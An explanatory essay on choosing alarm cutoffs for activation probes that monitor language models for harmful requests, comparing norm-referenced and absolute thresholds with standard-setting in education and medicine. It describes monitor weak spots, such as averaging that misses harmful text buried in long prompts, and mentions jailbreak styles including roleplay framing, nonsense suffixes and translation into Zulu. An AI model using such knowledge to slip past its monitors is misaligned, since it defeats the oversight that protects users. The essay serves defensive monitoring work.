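# Norm-referenced and absolute cutoffs for flagging concerning activations inside AI models

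## What an activation monitor reports, and two ways to read its score

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers in stages, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. An activation monitor is a separate, much smaller program that takes activations as input and outputs a score for some property, such as harmful intent in a user's request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put such monitors into user-facing versions of its Gemini models.

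Someone has to choose a cutoff, the score at or above which the monitor raises an alarm, and there are two broad ways to justify the choice. A norm-referenced cutoff flags scores that are unusually high compared with a chosen baseline population, much as a pupil's mark may be higher than those of 99% of the year group. An absolute cutoff is based on evidence of what a score indicates about harm, regardless of how common that score is. Educational testers have argued over this distinction since Robert Glaser drew it in 1963.

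### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries a list of numbers (a vector) for each token through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each vector in it holds 8,192 numbers. A monitor's designers typically pick a layer, often near the middle, and take each token's vector *x* at that layer. The model computes these vectors anyway, so the monitor adds almost no computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that it takes about a millionth of the computation needed for another language model to read the conversation.

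The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

*s* = *w*·*x* + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Developers train the weights *w* and the constant *b* on texts labelled harmful or harmless. They run the model over the texts, and an optimiser adjusts *w* and *b* until the harmful texts tend to score higher. Most probes then pass the score *s* through the logistic function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if a toy activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and the constant is −0.6, then *s* = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5, and σ(*s*) is about 0.62.

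In the safety report for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe for whether the model recognises an evaluation, without using an optimiser. It averaged the activations on prompts explicitly framed as tests, averaged them again on prompts that described the same situations without that framing, and used the difference as the probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) adds a small recurrent network before the probe, so that each token's score also reflects earlier tokens. The last step is still a weighted sum and a logistic function.

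A score can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation *x* as a much longer list, *z* = *f*(*Wx* + *c*), where *f* sets nearly all the entries to zero. A decoder then approximately reconstructs *x* from *z*, and training reduces the error. Each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature, a direction in activation space that researchers hope tracks a single concept. They guess the concept from the texts on which the feature is strongest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses an autoencoder with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers. The score can be the strength of a single feature, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) mention using features this way as probes on new transcripts. It can also be a weighted sum of many features, computed by a linear probe.

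Fomin works through a case of the second sort. The text is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. It casts the model as a character from a world without restrictions and asks about "energetic materials". A feature that Fomin describes as toxic roleplay had a strength of 1.62 and a weight of 9.84, so it added about 16 to the sum. A feature for chemicals and explosives added about 3. The final score was 0.896, against a cutoff of 0.5. The ten largest contributions total almost 60, but a score of 0.896 corresponds to a sum of only about 2.2, so the remaining features and the constant must have subtracted about 57. A list of top features therefore only partly explains why a text scored as it did.

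### From many token scores to one

A conversation yields thousands of token scores, and raising an alarm for each would be impractical. The operator has to choose an alarm unit, such as a token, a message, a transcript or a whole task, which the monitor flags once and a reviewer checks once. The operator also needs a rule for combining the token scores within that unit. The two obvious rules are the mean and the maximum, but the mean can miss a short harmful passage and the maximum can cause false alarms. Suppose a chat of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of ten tokens that each score 0.9, while every other token scores 0.05. The mean is about 0.06, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 0.9. But an innocent chat with one stray token at 0.9 also has a maximum of 0.9.

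Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A linear probe that averaged across tokens missed 99% of the cyberattack requests buried in long prompts. One of their probes that took maxima instead missed none, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried a compromise between the mean and the maximum. They keep a moving average, weighting each new token's score equally with the previous average, and take the highest value it reaches. A single token scoring 1 among zeros raises the average only to 0.5, while five in a row raise it to 0.97. But McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean generally beat the maximum at detecting high-stakes conversations, where a model's output could do substantial damage. They suggest that the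 stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

An error rate also depends on whether alarms are counted per step or per task. If a probe flags 5% of harmless steps and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless ten-step task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao (2026) uses this calculation in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* to argue that a false-alarm figure means little until its unit is clear.

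### Why a raw score has no unit

Multiplying every weight and the constant term in a linear probe by ten multiplies every score by ten but leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. A cutoff ten times higher then flags exactly the same texts. A raw score of 5 is therefore neither high nor low by itself, unlike a temperature of 40 degrees.

A feature that is twice as strong does not necessarily indicate twice as much of the concept. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) points out that a standard autoencoder computes a feature's strength from both the length and the direction of the activation vector. Length has little effect on the model's own processing, because most modern models rescale the vector before each stage. In the paper's experiments, swapping directions between random pairs of tokens changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping lengths. Different features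 also run on different scales. One fix, in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is to divide each feature by its typical size on clean training texts before the probe weighs it. This helps, but it also makes the score relative to a population before anyone has set a cutoff.

The logistic function's output is a probability only if the probe is calibrated, which means that about 70% of all texts scoring 0.7 really have the property. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) checked this in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, using probes that detect correct medical answers on four models and four styles of writing. Scores and observed frequencies differed by 0.34 on average, and they concluded that the raw outputs "cannot be read as probabilities of correctness". For one model, the best cutoff ranged from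 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. McKenzie and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted to send the most uncertain cases to a larger model. Their probe's most uncertain cases were not at 0.5, so they sent the cases nearest the median score.

The training mix is part of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information on bioweapons. Even if a probe were perfectly calibrated on that mix, a score of 0.5 would mean even odds only if half of the prompts it monitored also sought such information.

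### Counting errors

Once there is a cutoff, four counts describe how well it does. Here is an invented monitor that has scored 10,000 chats, for which somebody knows the truth:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 42 | 58 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 141 | 9,859 | 10,000 |

The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless units that the monitor flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The **detection rate** (or true-positive rate) is the share of harmful units that it flags, here 42 of 100, or 42%. These figures are realistic, since the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a detection rate of 43% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The **base rate** is the share of all units that are harmful, here 1%. **Precision** (or positive predictive value) is the share of flagged units that are harmful, here 42 of 141, or about 30%. Unlike the false-positive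 and detection rates, precision falls as the base rate falls.

Research papers often lead with a different number, the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random harmful unit scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(*S*₊ > *S*₋) + ½ Pr(*S*₊ = *S*₋)

Here *S*₊ is the score of the harmful unit and *S*₋ that of the harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the formula has no cutoff, AUROC is useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to performance at any one cutoff. For example, a monitor that detects nothing while its false-positive rate is below 1%, and everything once the rate is higher, has an AUROC of 0.99. It would still be useless to an operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.5%. Gao found a similar problem in practice with a monitor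 for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.92. With its cutoff set for a false-positive rate of at most 5%, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues replace ordinary AUROC with a version that weights false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% evenly on a logarithmic scale.

### One score, two readings

Suppose the invented monitor's cutoff is a raw score of 2.7, and a chat scores exactly 2.7. That score can be interpreted as "higher than 99% of ordinary chats" or as "at this score or above, 30% of the transcripts that reviewers read were harmful". Both interpretations fit the table if "ordinary" means harmless and the reviewers read every flagged transcript.

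The two readings need different evidence. The percentile requires only ordinary chats and a way to rank them. It needs no harmful examples, which is useful when the harm has hardly ever happened. But the percentile doesn't measure harm. About 1% of the baseline lies above its own 99th percentile even if every chat in it is innocent, and 2.7 might have been a middling score if professional security testers had written the baseline chats. The 30% is a claim about harm, so someone must have labelled transcripts accurately to support it. It is also an average over all the alarms, and a chat that only just reaches the cutoff is probably less likely to be harmful than one far above it.

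Anthropic has used percentiles to decide what to examine more closely, which seems the right way to use them. According to *Section 4b*, a web summary of the Mythos Preview report, the company sampled transcripts from the model's training, flagged those with feature strengths at the 99th percentile, and then clustered them and filtered for worrying behaviour. The report's examples of unspoken test awareness come from the top 5% of probe scores. Anthropic found that probe noisy and picked only examples that a second method also flagged.

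### A fixed number is not yet an absolute cutoff

The word "absolute" can be confusing because people also use it for any fixed number. How someone chose the cutoff, whether anyone updates it later, and what an alarm means are separate questions.

A cutoff can stay fixed and still be norm-referenced, as in the cyber-misuse monitor of Alfano and colleagues. They set its cutoffs so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions would raise an alarm, then froze them. These cutoffs are norm-referenced because an alarm means only that few of those harmless sessions scored so high. The team used labels to keep harmful sessions out of the baseline, but used no evidence about harmful sessions to set the cutoffs. The alarm rate still varied between populations. The same cutoffs flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. If the team had recomputed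 the percentile for each new population, the cutoffs would have changed, but an alarm would still have meant that a score was unusual for that group. An absolute cutoff can change too, for instance when reviewers label more cases or when a missed attack becomes more harmful.

Much classification software uses a default cutoff of 0.5. This number is fixed, but it doesn't correspond to a percentile of any population, and without calibration on the traffic being monitored it has no particular connection to harm. When Fomin tested probes on datasets they had not seen in training, the best cutoff ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Kramár and colleagues chose their cutoff by assigning explicit weights to missed attacks and false alarms, then minimising the weighted total over labelled data. Their cutoff is also a fixed number, but it is absolute because it was derived from the labels and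 the weights.

The two approaches sometimes give nearly the same cutoff. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) sets two cutoffs for a probe that detects errors in a model's reasoning. One is the 99th percentile of scores on clean samples. The other comes from Youden's rule, which uses labelled errors to find the point where the detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by the most. On runs where the probe separated clean samples from corrupted ones well, the two cutoffs were nearly equal. They would then flag nearly the same samples, but labelled errors would still be needed to measure how many errors either cutoff catches.

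## What each kind of cutoff claims: the debate in testing and medicine

During the Second World War the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing their scores with those of earlier trainees, the norm group. Those scores varied widely, so a percentile was a good guide to whom to pick when places were short. After the war Glaser worked on programmed instruction, in which students took small steps, got immediate feedback and had to complete each step correctly before going on. The designers kept revising the material until nearly everyone reached the objective. James Popham, who joined the debate in the 1960s, recalls in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) that this success made percentiles useless. If 38 of 40 students spell at least 48 of 50 words correctly, a student who spells 47 is near the bottom of the class but can obviously spell.

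Glaser's 1963 article proposed comparing a score with a defined set of skills instead of with other people's scores. In Popham's example, a year-long spelling course covers 250 hard words, and students are tested on a representative sample of them. A student who gets 90% of the sample right can probably spell about 225 of the 250 words. The same student might be at the 30th percentile or the 98th, depending on how well the norm group spells. A school can use percentiles to decide who should get scarce remedial lessons, but they don't show how much of the list anyone knows.

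### The criterion was not a pass mark

Many people later took the "criterion" in criterion-referenced testing to be the passing score. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traced how this happened. Glaser had borrowed the word from older work on test validation, where a criterion is the real behaviour that a test should predict, such as an employee's speed and accuracy at a cash register. He pictured achievement as a continuum, with behaviours at each point, so that a score would show what a person could do. Robert Mager's 1962 book on teaching objectives added fixed performance standards, such as solving at least seven linear equations in thirty minutes. Popham and T. R. Husek combined the two vocabularies in 1969, and teachers soon said "setting the criterion" when they meant choosing a cutoff.

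Glaser was partly responsible for the confusion, because he also called for "minimum levels of performance" in his article. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, found two separate ideas in that article, absolute standards and a specification of test content. Popham admits that his article with Husek didn't settle the matter. By the end of the 1970s most specialists took "criterion" to mean the domain of skill. Linn (2003), in *Performance Standards*, adds that Glaser's conception didn't require a cutoff.

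The two claims need different evidence. A fair sample from the word list is enough to support the claim that a student can spell about 90% of the words, but not the claim that 90% is good enough for a newspaper proofreader. For the second claim, someone has to know, or at least judge, how much harm proofreaders' mistakes do.

### Why such a test needs no spread of scores

Popham and Husek drew a further conclusion, which Dziuban and Vickery (1973), in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, took up in their review of the field. A test that ranks people has to spread them out, but a test of mastery does not. This went against the usual statistics for judging a test. Reliability, for example, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

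reliability = *V*(true) / (*V*(true) + *V*(error))

Suppose that before a course the real differences between students have a variance of 80 and the test's random error has a variance of 20. Reliability is 80/100, or 0.8. The course then works so well that the variance of the real differences falls to 5. Reliability drops to 5/25, or 0.2, although the test is as precise as before. A test developer who followed the usual rules would throw out every question that the whole class answered correctly, and so remove the material that the teacher had taught best.

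Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, called the argument an error because it relies on statistics from a single sample. Scores may not vary within a well-taught class, but they should vary across the wider population the test is meant for. If pupils who never took the course also get full marks, the test can't show that anyone learned anything. Both sides seem right. Low variance in one group is no reason to reject a test, but someone still has to try it on people who lack the skill.

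### How panels choose a cutoff

Licensing boards and schools still had to decide who passed. Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* reports that by 1986 one reviewer had counted 38 methods for setting a cutoff, though three or four of them accounted for nearly all the use. Judges look at the questions in some methods and at the candidates in others.

**Angoff's method**, from 1971, starts with the questions. A panel agrees on a description of the minimally acceptable candidate, who only just deserves to pass. Each judge reads every question and estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer it correctly. Adding up one judge's probabilities gives the score that this judge expects from the borderline candidate. The cutoff is the average of these totals:

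cutoff = (1/*R*) Σⱼ Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ

Here *R* is the number of judges and *p*ᵢⱼ is judge *j*'s probability for question *i*.

Cizek gives an example with 13 judges and ten questions. The most lenient judge gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 6.3. The strictest judge's total was 7.9. The average over all 13 was about 7.4, so a candidate needed eight correct answers to pass. These figures come from a second round of estimates. In the first round, the totals ranged more widely, from 5.7 to 8.2. Judges often see one another's estimates between rounds, so some of the convergence may come from social influence.

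Two other methods that start from the questions come up often in the debate. In Leo Nedelsky's 1954 method, judges cross out the options that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong and assume the candidate guesses at random among the rest. If they cross out two of five options, the candidate has a 1/3 probability of answering correctly. The method allows a probability of 1/2 or 1 but nothing in between, and judges seldom choose 1, which may be why its cutoffs tend to be low. In Robert Ebel's method, judges sort the questions by relevance and difficulty, then estimate a success rate for each category.

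In **the contrasting-groups method**, teachers who know the candidates sort them into competent and not competent without using the test scores. The panel then plots the scores of both groups and puts the cutoff where the two curves cross, which minimises the total number of misclassified people if the curves show head counts. Equivalently, the panel can find the score at which half of the candidates with that score are judged competent. If teachers judge 6 of the 20 candidates who scored 60 to be competent, 10 of the 20 who scored 65, and 15 of the 20 who scored 70, the cutoff is 65. The panel can move it up or down if one kind of error is worse than the other.

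The result depends heavily on who is in the groups. Shepard's *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* reports that when New Jersey tried the method on an 11th-grade mathematics test, the scores of "competent" and "not competent" pupils overlapped so much that the statistically chosen cutoff passed everyone. One possible reason is that the weakest pupils had already dropped out of school, so teachers labeled pupils "not competent" who would have been marginal elsewhere.

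**The borderline-group method** uses only the candidates whom judges can't confidently place on either side, and sets the cutoff at their median score. If five borderline candidates score 58, 61, 64, 66 and 71, the cutoff is 64. The calculation is quick, but it can be hard to find enough borderline candidates. Judges may also call candidates borderline because they know little about them. Shepard sees no advantage in this method over contrasting groups.

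### Glass's objection and the replies

Glass thought all of this was false precision. He reviewed six families of methods and concluded that every cutoff was "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". A journal version of the monograph, published in 1978, started the main dispute.

Glass's best evidence was an experiment by Barbara Andrew and James Hecht. Eight judges set a standard for a 180-question professional exam twice, once by Ebel's method and once by Nedelsky's. Ebel's method put the borderline candidate at 69% correct and Nedelsky's at 46%. He estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under the first standard and 63% under the second. Those pass rates rest on rough assumptions. He put the average score at 90 and assumed that scores ran from 45 to 180, but a symmetrical distribution over that range would be centred on 112.5. With that centre, the pass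 rates would be about 30% and 91%, still a gap of around 60 percentage points.

In *An Evaluation of Pass/Fail Decisions through Norm- and Criterion-Referenced Assessments*, Cuhadar and Gelbal (2021) gave a 20-question test to 107 students in Turkey and compared the pass rates from applying four cutoffs to the same scores. Two of the cutoffs were norm-referenced and used T-scores, which rescale the class's scores to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

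| Method | Kind of cutoff | Cutoff | Students passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-score of 50 | Norm-referenced | The class average | 47% |
| T-score of 60 | Norm-referenced | One standard deviation above average | 16% |
| Angoff | Absolute | 13.20 correct answers | 23% |
| Nedelsky | Absolute | 8.52 correct answers | 78% |

The two absolute cutoffs were further apart than the two norm-referenced ones. Individual experts also disagreed within each method, with totals from 9.90 to 17.15 for Angoff and from 5.28 to 15.58 for Nedelsky. Cuhadar and Gelbal favour Nedelsky's method because its decisions agreed best with whether the students passed the course. Glass objected to this kind of argument in 1976, because when one cutoff is justified by its agreement with another, someone still has to justify the other.

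He also argued that competence has no natural minimum for the judges to find. He compared it to the "minimal lethal dose" that toxicologists once sought for each poison. They gave up the idea in the 1920s because animals of the same species die at different doses. A fixed percentage also means different things on different sets of questions. New Jersey pupils averaged 86% on addition problems written vertically and 46% on problems written horizontally, so the difficulty of meeting a standard of "80% correct at addition" would depend on the page layout.

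Glass preferred comparisons, especially whether performance was going up or down. He described a Florida school district that replaced its definition of intellectual disability, an IQ below 75, with a stricter one that combined several cutoffs, apparently without anyone working out how many pupils would meet it. In September 1975, large numbers of pupils moved into ordinary classes, where teachers had no training or materials for them, and the district soon went back to the old rule. Glass would have lowered the share of pupils in special classes from 10% to 7% or 8% and watched what happened. He conceded that someone would then have to decide how much change was enough, which again requires a cutoff.

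Popham replied in 1978 that a cutoff depends on judgement but need not be "arbitrary" in the sense of capricious, because careful people can make that judgement for good reasons. Others replied that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepts this only where somebody is going to make pass-fail decisions anyway and the benefits of a standard outweigh the misclassifications. A licensing board has to make such decisions, but a state that wants to know whether its schools are improving can look at average scores instead. Linn thinks that pass marks used for that purpose have done more harm than good.

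His evidence includes the "proficient" label that American states had to define under a 2001 education law. Each state worked out a starting percentage of proficient pupils from its own test, using a formula based on low-scoring schools and groups. For eighth-grade mathematics, Arizona's figure was 7% and North Carolina's was 74.6%. On a national test given in both states, 21% of Arizona's pupils and 30% of North Carolina's were proficient. This gap was much smaller than the one between the state figures because the two states had set very different cutoffs for "proficient".

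Later defenders gave up the idea that there is a true cutoff to discover. Cizek defines standard setting as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that produces a cutoff, and compares it to due process in law. Michael Kane separated the performance standard, which describes the lowest adequate performance, from the passing score, the number that puts that description into practice. This distinction lets critics ask whether they disagree about what competence is or about which score represents it.

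These are good reasons to prefer a documented panel to a superintendent's hunch, but they don't solve the problem Glass raised, because two panels can each follow their rules and still pass very different numbers of people. Ronald Hambleton argued that the methods give different results because they define mastery differently. Shepard answered that a school board can't see those differences when every result is labeled "minimal competence". She prefers Angoff's method partly because it is simple enough that judges remain aware they are "pulling the probabilities from thin air". Her reasoning seems sound, and it applies to any procedure whose arithmetic looks more exact than its inputs.

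### Judges consult norms anyway

Judges who set absolute standards base their expectations on people they have seen, even though such standards are supposed to be independent of how other people score. Shepard points out that if everybody worked out relativity on the way to work, nobody would have thought Einstein a genius. Similarly, a panel's expectations of a borderline physician reflect what other physicians have learned. Many Angoff panels make the comparison explicit by telling judges what share of real candidates answered each question correctly.

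Panels that ignore such information can set unworkable standards. One group of researchers found that expert committees often set standards that would have failed more than half of the candidates, although all of them had completed accredited training and supervised work. In Georgia, officials built a teaching exam from minimal content, set a low cutoff, and then lowered it by three standard errors to be safe. Too few teachers still passed to fill the vacancies, so the officials discarded the standard. The committee for an American landscape architecture exam switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's because it wanted a higher pass rate, though it presumably still called the new cutoff an absolute standard.

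Shepard therefore suggests discussing the pass rate openly. California had set the cutoff for its early school-leaving exam at the median score of a representative sample of graduating seniors. This cutoff didn't change with each day's candidates, although some critics objected that a pupil's result should not depend on who else took the test. If a panel had instead judged the questions and arrived at a cutoff that three-quarters of seniors would fail, few people would have accepted it as a standard for leaving school early. A percentile can thus serve as a check on an absolute judgement, but only if the norm group is the right one, and choosing that group raises its own problems.

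### Hofstee's compromise

The Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee combined both kinds of evidence in one calculation. Judges name a maximum and minimum cutoff, and the highest and lowest failure rates they would accept. The maximum cutoff is a score that would satisfy them even if every student reached it, and the minimum is a score they would not go below even if no student reached it.

Training slides from the University of Warwick (2013) give an example with cutoffs from 46 to 52 and failure rates from 2% to 8%. On a graph of failure rate against cutoff, the judges' line runs from the lowest cutoff and highest failure rate (46, 8%) to the highest cutoff and lowest failure rate (52, 2%). Its equation is

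*f* = 54 − *c*

where *c* is the cutoff and *f* is the percentage who fail. Once the students have taken the exam, the examiners plot the failure rate that each possible cutoff would really produce. The final cutoff is where that curve crosses the judges' line.

Suppose 3% of students would fail with a cutoff of 46, 4% with 48, 5% with 49 and 7% with 51. The curve crosses the line at 49, because 54 − 49 = 5. The next year's exam is harder, and 6% would fail with a cutoff of 46, 7% with 47 and 10% with 49. The crossing is now at 47, so Hofstee's method lowers the cutoff by two points and the failure rate rises from 5% to 7%. Keeping the cutoff at 49 would have doubled the failure rate, and keeping the failure rate at 5% would have required a cutoff below the judges' minimum of 46.

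Sometimes there is no solution. If 15% of students would fail even with a cutoff of 46, the curve never meets the line inside the limits, and the judges have to decide which limit to relax. The lack of a solution shows that their view of adequate work and their tolerance for failures don't fit the students they have.

Examiners can add evidence about later outcomes. The University of Calgary's *Standard Setting for Courses* describes a modified version for medical students that limits the failure rate to between 0% and 20%. Its graph also shows the median course score of earlier students who passed the course but later failed the national licensing exam. Even with this warning from past results, the limits on the failure rate are still a matter of policy.

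### Reference limits and decision limits in medicine

Laboratory medicine has the same two kinds of cutoff under different names. A reference limit is based on the values found in healthy people, while a decision limit is the level at which doctors should act, given what is likely to happen to the patient.

A laboratory sets an ordinary reference range by measuring a group of apparently healthy people and taking the middle 95% of their results, so 5% of that group falls outside the range by construction. False alarms add up over blood tests as they do over the steps of a task, so a healthy person who has 20 independent tests will probably get at least one "abnormal" result.

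Cardiac troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood, has a stricter reference limit, the 99th percentile of healthy people. On one widely used test for troponin I, this is about 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men, so a result of 20 is high for a woman and normal for a man. Doctors treat a result above the limit as a sign of heart injury, but to diagnose a heart attack they also look for a rise or fall between repeated samples and for evidence of a blocked blood supply, such as chest pain or changes on an electrocardiogram. Kidney disease and severe infections can also raise troponin.

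The 99th percentile is useful here because doctors know from physiology and from patients' later health that cardiac troponin in the blood indicates heart damage. The percentile itself only provides a convenient threshold for concern.

Cholesterol cutoffs, by contrast, are based on the risk of dying from heart disease. American guidelines long described a total cholesterol below 200 milligrams per decilitre as desirable and 240 or more as high. Around 1990 about half of American adults were at 200 or above, so a reference range drawn from the same population would have included most of them. Among the more than 350,000 men screened for the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the death rate from heart disease rose steadily with cholesterol, with no sudden jump at 200 or 240.

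A decision limit can therefore rest on excellent evidence and still involve a choice. The studies show the risk at each cholesterol level, and guideline committees weigh that risk against the cost and side effects of treatment. Since 2013, American guidelines have relied more on a patient's estimated ten-year risk, with cholesterol as one input alongside age, blood pressure and smoking. The committees still have to decide how much risk justifies a statin, but they can at least debate the risk directly.

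Occasionally the outcomes suggest a natural place for the cutoff. Glass accepted that an abrupt bend in the curve would be a persuasive reason to put the cutoff there, though he didn't expect to find one in education. Diabetes comes fairly close to having such a bend. Eye damage typical of the disease is rare at low levels of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and becomes much more common at around 6.5%, the usual diagnostic cutoff.

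### What carries over to activation scores

The examiners' habit of comparing methods is worth copying. A monitor's operator can set cutoffs by two defensible methods, apply both to the same transcripts, and count the alarms that appear under only one. If that number is large, the alarms depend heavily on the choice of method, and the operator should say so. Kane's distinction also applies easily to monitors. People can discuss a standard such as "flag requests for practical help with building a weapon" before anyone looks at a score, which they can't do with "flag everything above 2.7."

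Some monitors may not need a cutoff. Glass noted that civil-service examiners ranked candidates and counted down the list until they filled the vacancies. A team that can read 200 transcripts a day could likewise read the 200 highest-scoring ones. This makes good use of the reviewers' time, but the 200th transcript might be harmless on a quiet day and dangerous during an attack. A monitor that blocks answers in real time can't wait for the day's ranking, so it needs a cutoff in advance, much as a licensing board does.

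Hofstee's method needs more care when applied to monitors. Examiners let the cutoff fall after a hard exam because they assume that the exam changed more than the students did. Similarly, a monitor's operator would raise the cutoff when too many chats trigger alarms. That is sensible if a software update has shifted all the scores. But if the extra alarms come from a real wave of misuse, raising the cutoff would make the monitor less sensitive when the operator most needs to catch misuse. A limit on alarms is best treated as a limit on staff time, with a separate check on why the number of alarms rose.

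Angoff's method requires judges to read an exam question and imagine how a weak candidate would answer it. It doesn't transfer, at least not to the activations themselves, because nobody can look at a list of 8,192 numbers and estimate what a borderline harmful chat would score. The contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods are more promising, because reviewers can sort transcripts without seeing the scores and then compare the groups. New Jersey's experience suggests that the cutoff will depend heavily on which transcripts they sort. If the harmful examples are all mild, they may overlap so much with harmless ones that the statistically best cutoff flags nothing. Using only blatant examples will probably set the cutoff too high to catch subtler attempts.

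The largest difference is in what the score refers to. The spelling test's questions come from a list of 250 words, and anyone can check whether they are a fair sample of it. A probe's score usually refers only to its training labels. Its developers may have written a policy about what counts as harmful, but the policy isn't used in training, and the optimiser will use anything in the activations that separates the two sets of examples, including their style or format. Glass's pupils did worse when the addition problems were written across the page, and Mishra and colleagues' probes were similarly sensitive to writing style.

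Developers could make a probe more like the spelling test by listing the kinds of request it should catch, writing examples of each, and measuring how many of the examples it flags at its cutoff. The result would be criterion-referenced in Glaser's original sense, but it would show how well the probe catches the listed kinds of request, not whether any particular flagged chat is harmful.

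## Choosing the baseline population

A hospital laboratory recruits healthy volunteers to set a reference range. The operator of an activation monitor has to decide which texts will play the volunteers' part, and an alarm means something different with each choice:

| Baseline population | What an alarm at its 99th percentile means |
|---|---|
| Curated harmless prompts | The text scores higher than 99% of tidy, harmless requests |
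| Live traffic | The text is in the top 1% of what users really send, harmful texts included |
| Hard harmless cases that resemble harm | The text scores higher than 99% of harmless texts on the same dangerous subject |
| The same user or task type | The text is unusual for this user or this kind of work |
| An earlier model | The new model's score is one that the old model rarely reached |

Hard harmless cases matter most where legitimate and dangerous work look alike. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The probe they selected for further tests flagged 6.7% of these requests and 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. A cutoff set on the hard requests alone would have to be higher, so it would rarely interrupt an ordinary programmer but would miss more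 attacks. The team instead counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times as bad as one on a hard request.

Many athletes take cognitive tests before the season so that a doctor can later compare an injured player's results with that player's own healthy baseline. *Socioeconomic status and race as social determinants of health* favours this practice because comparison with group norms can produce more false positives or more false negatives. A personal baseline would avoid flagging a professional security tester every day, but it would also miss a criminal who has asked for malware every day since opening the account. A new account also has no history to compare with.

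An earlier model is a natural baseline for checking whether training has changed something, but harmless changes also move scores. Research on detecting hidden statistical marks in AI-written text gives some idea of how much. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) set a cutoff that would falsely flag about 1% of a model's own unmarked text. The same cutoff flagged 4.5% of the text from a harmlessly retrained version of one model, and 3.2% for another. That detector scores text instead of activations, so the figures may not carry over. Still, a rise in alarms after an update is weak evidence that the new model is worse.

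### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how cutoffs set on tidy prompts perform on real ones. They ran five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models. The first is a linear probe. The second, GradSafe, compares a prompt's gradients (how the model's weights would have to change to fit a given reply) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. The third, HiddenDetect, checks the activations for signs of refusal, and the fourth, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with a bank of stored examples. The fifth measures only how surprising the text is and doesn't use the model's internals. The attacks came from twelve families, including meaningless suffixes, persuasive rewording and translation into Zulu.

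The team set each cutoff twice, both times aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. The first baseline was 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The second was about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of what real users typed into a chatbot. They then counted false alarms on 500 other harmless ToxicChat prompts. These are the results for two of the detectors:

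| Model | MTK: false positives, Dolly cutoff | Linear probe: false positives, Dolly cutoff | Linear probe: attacks detected, Dolly cutoff | Linear probe: attacks detected, ToxicChat cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

MTK's false-positive rate was thus two to five times the target. With only 200 prompts in the baseline, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. A ToxicChat baseline of the same size as the Dolly one also did better, so the problem was the kind of prompt. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, the Dolly cutoffs produced false-positive rates above the target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

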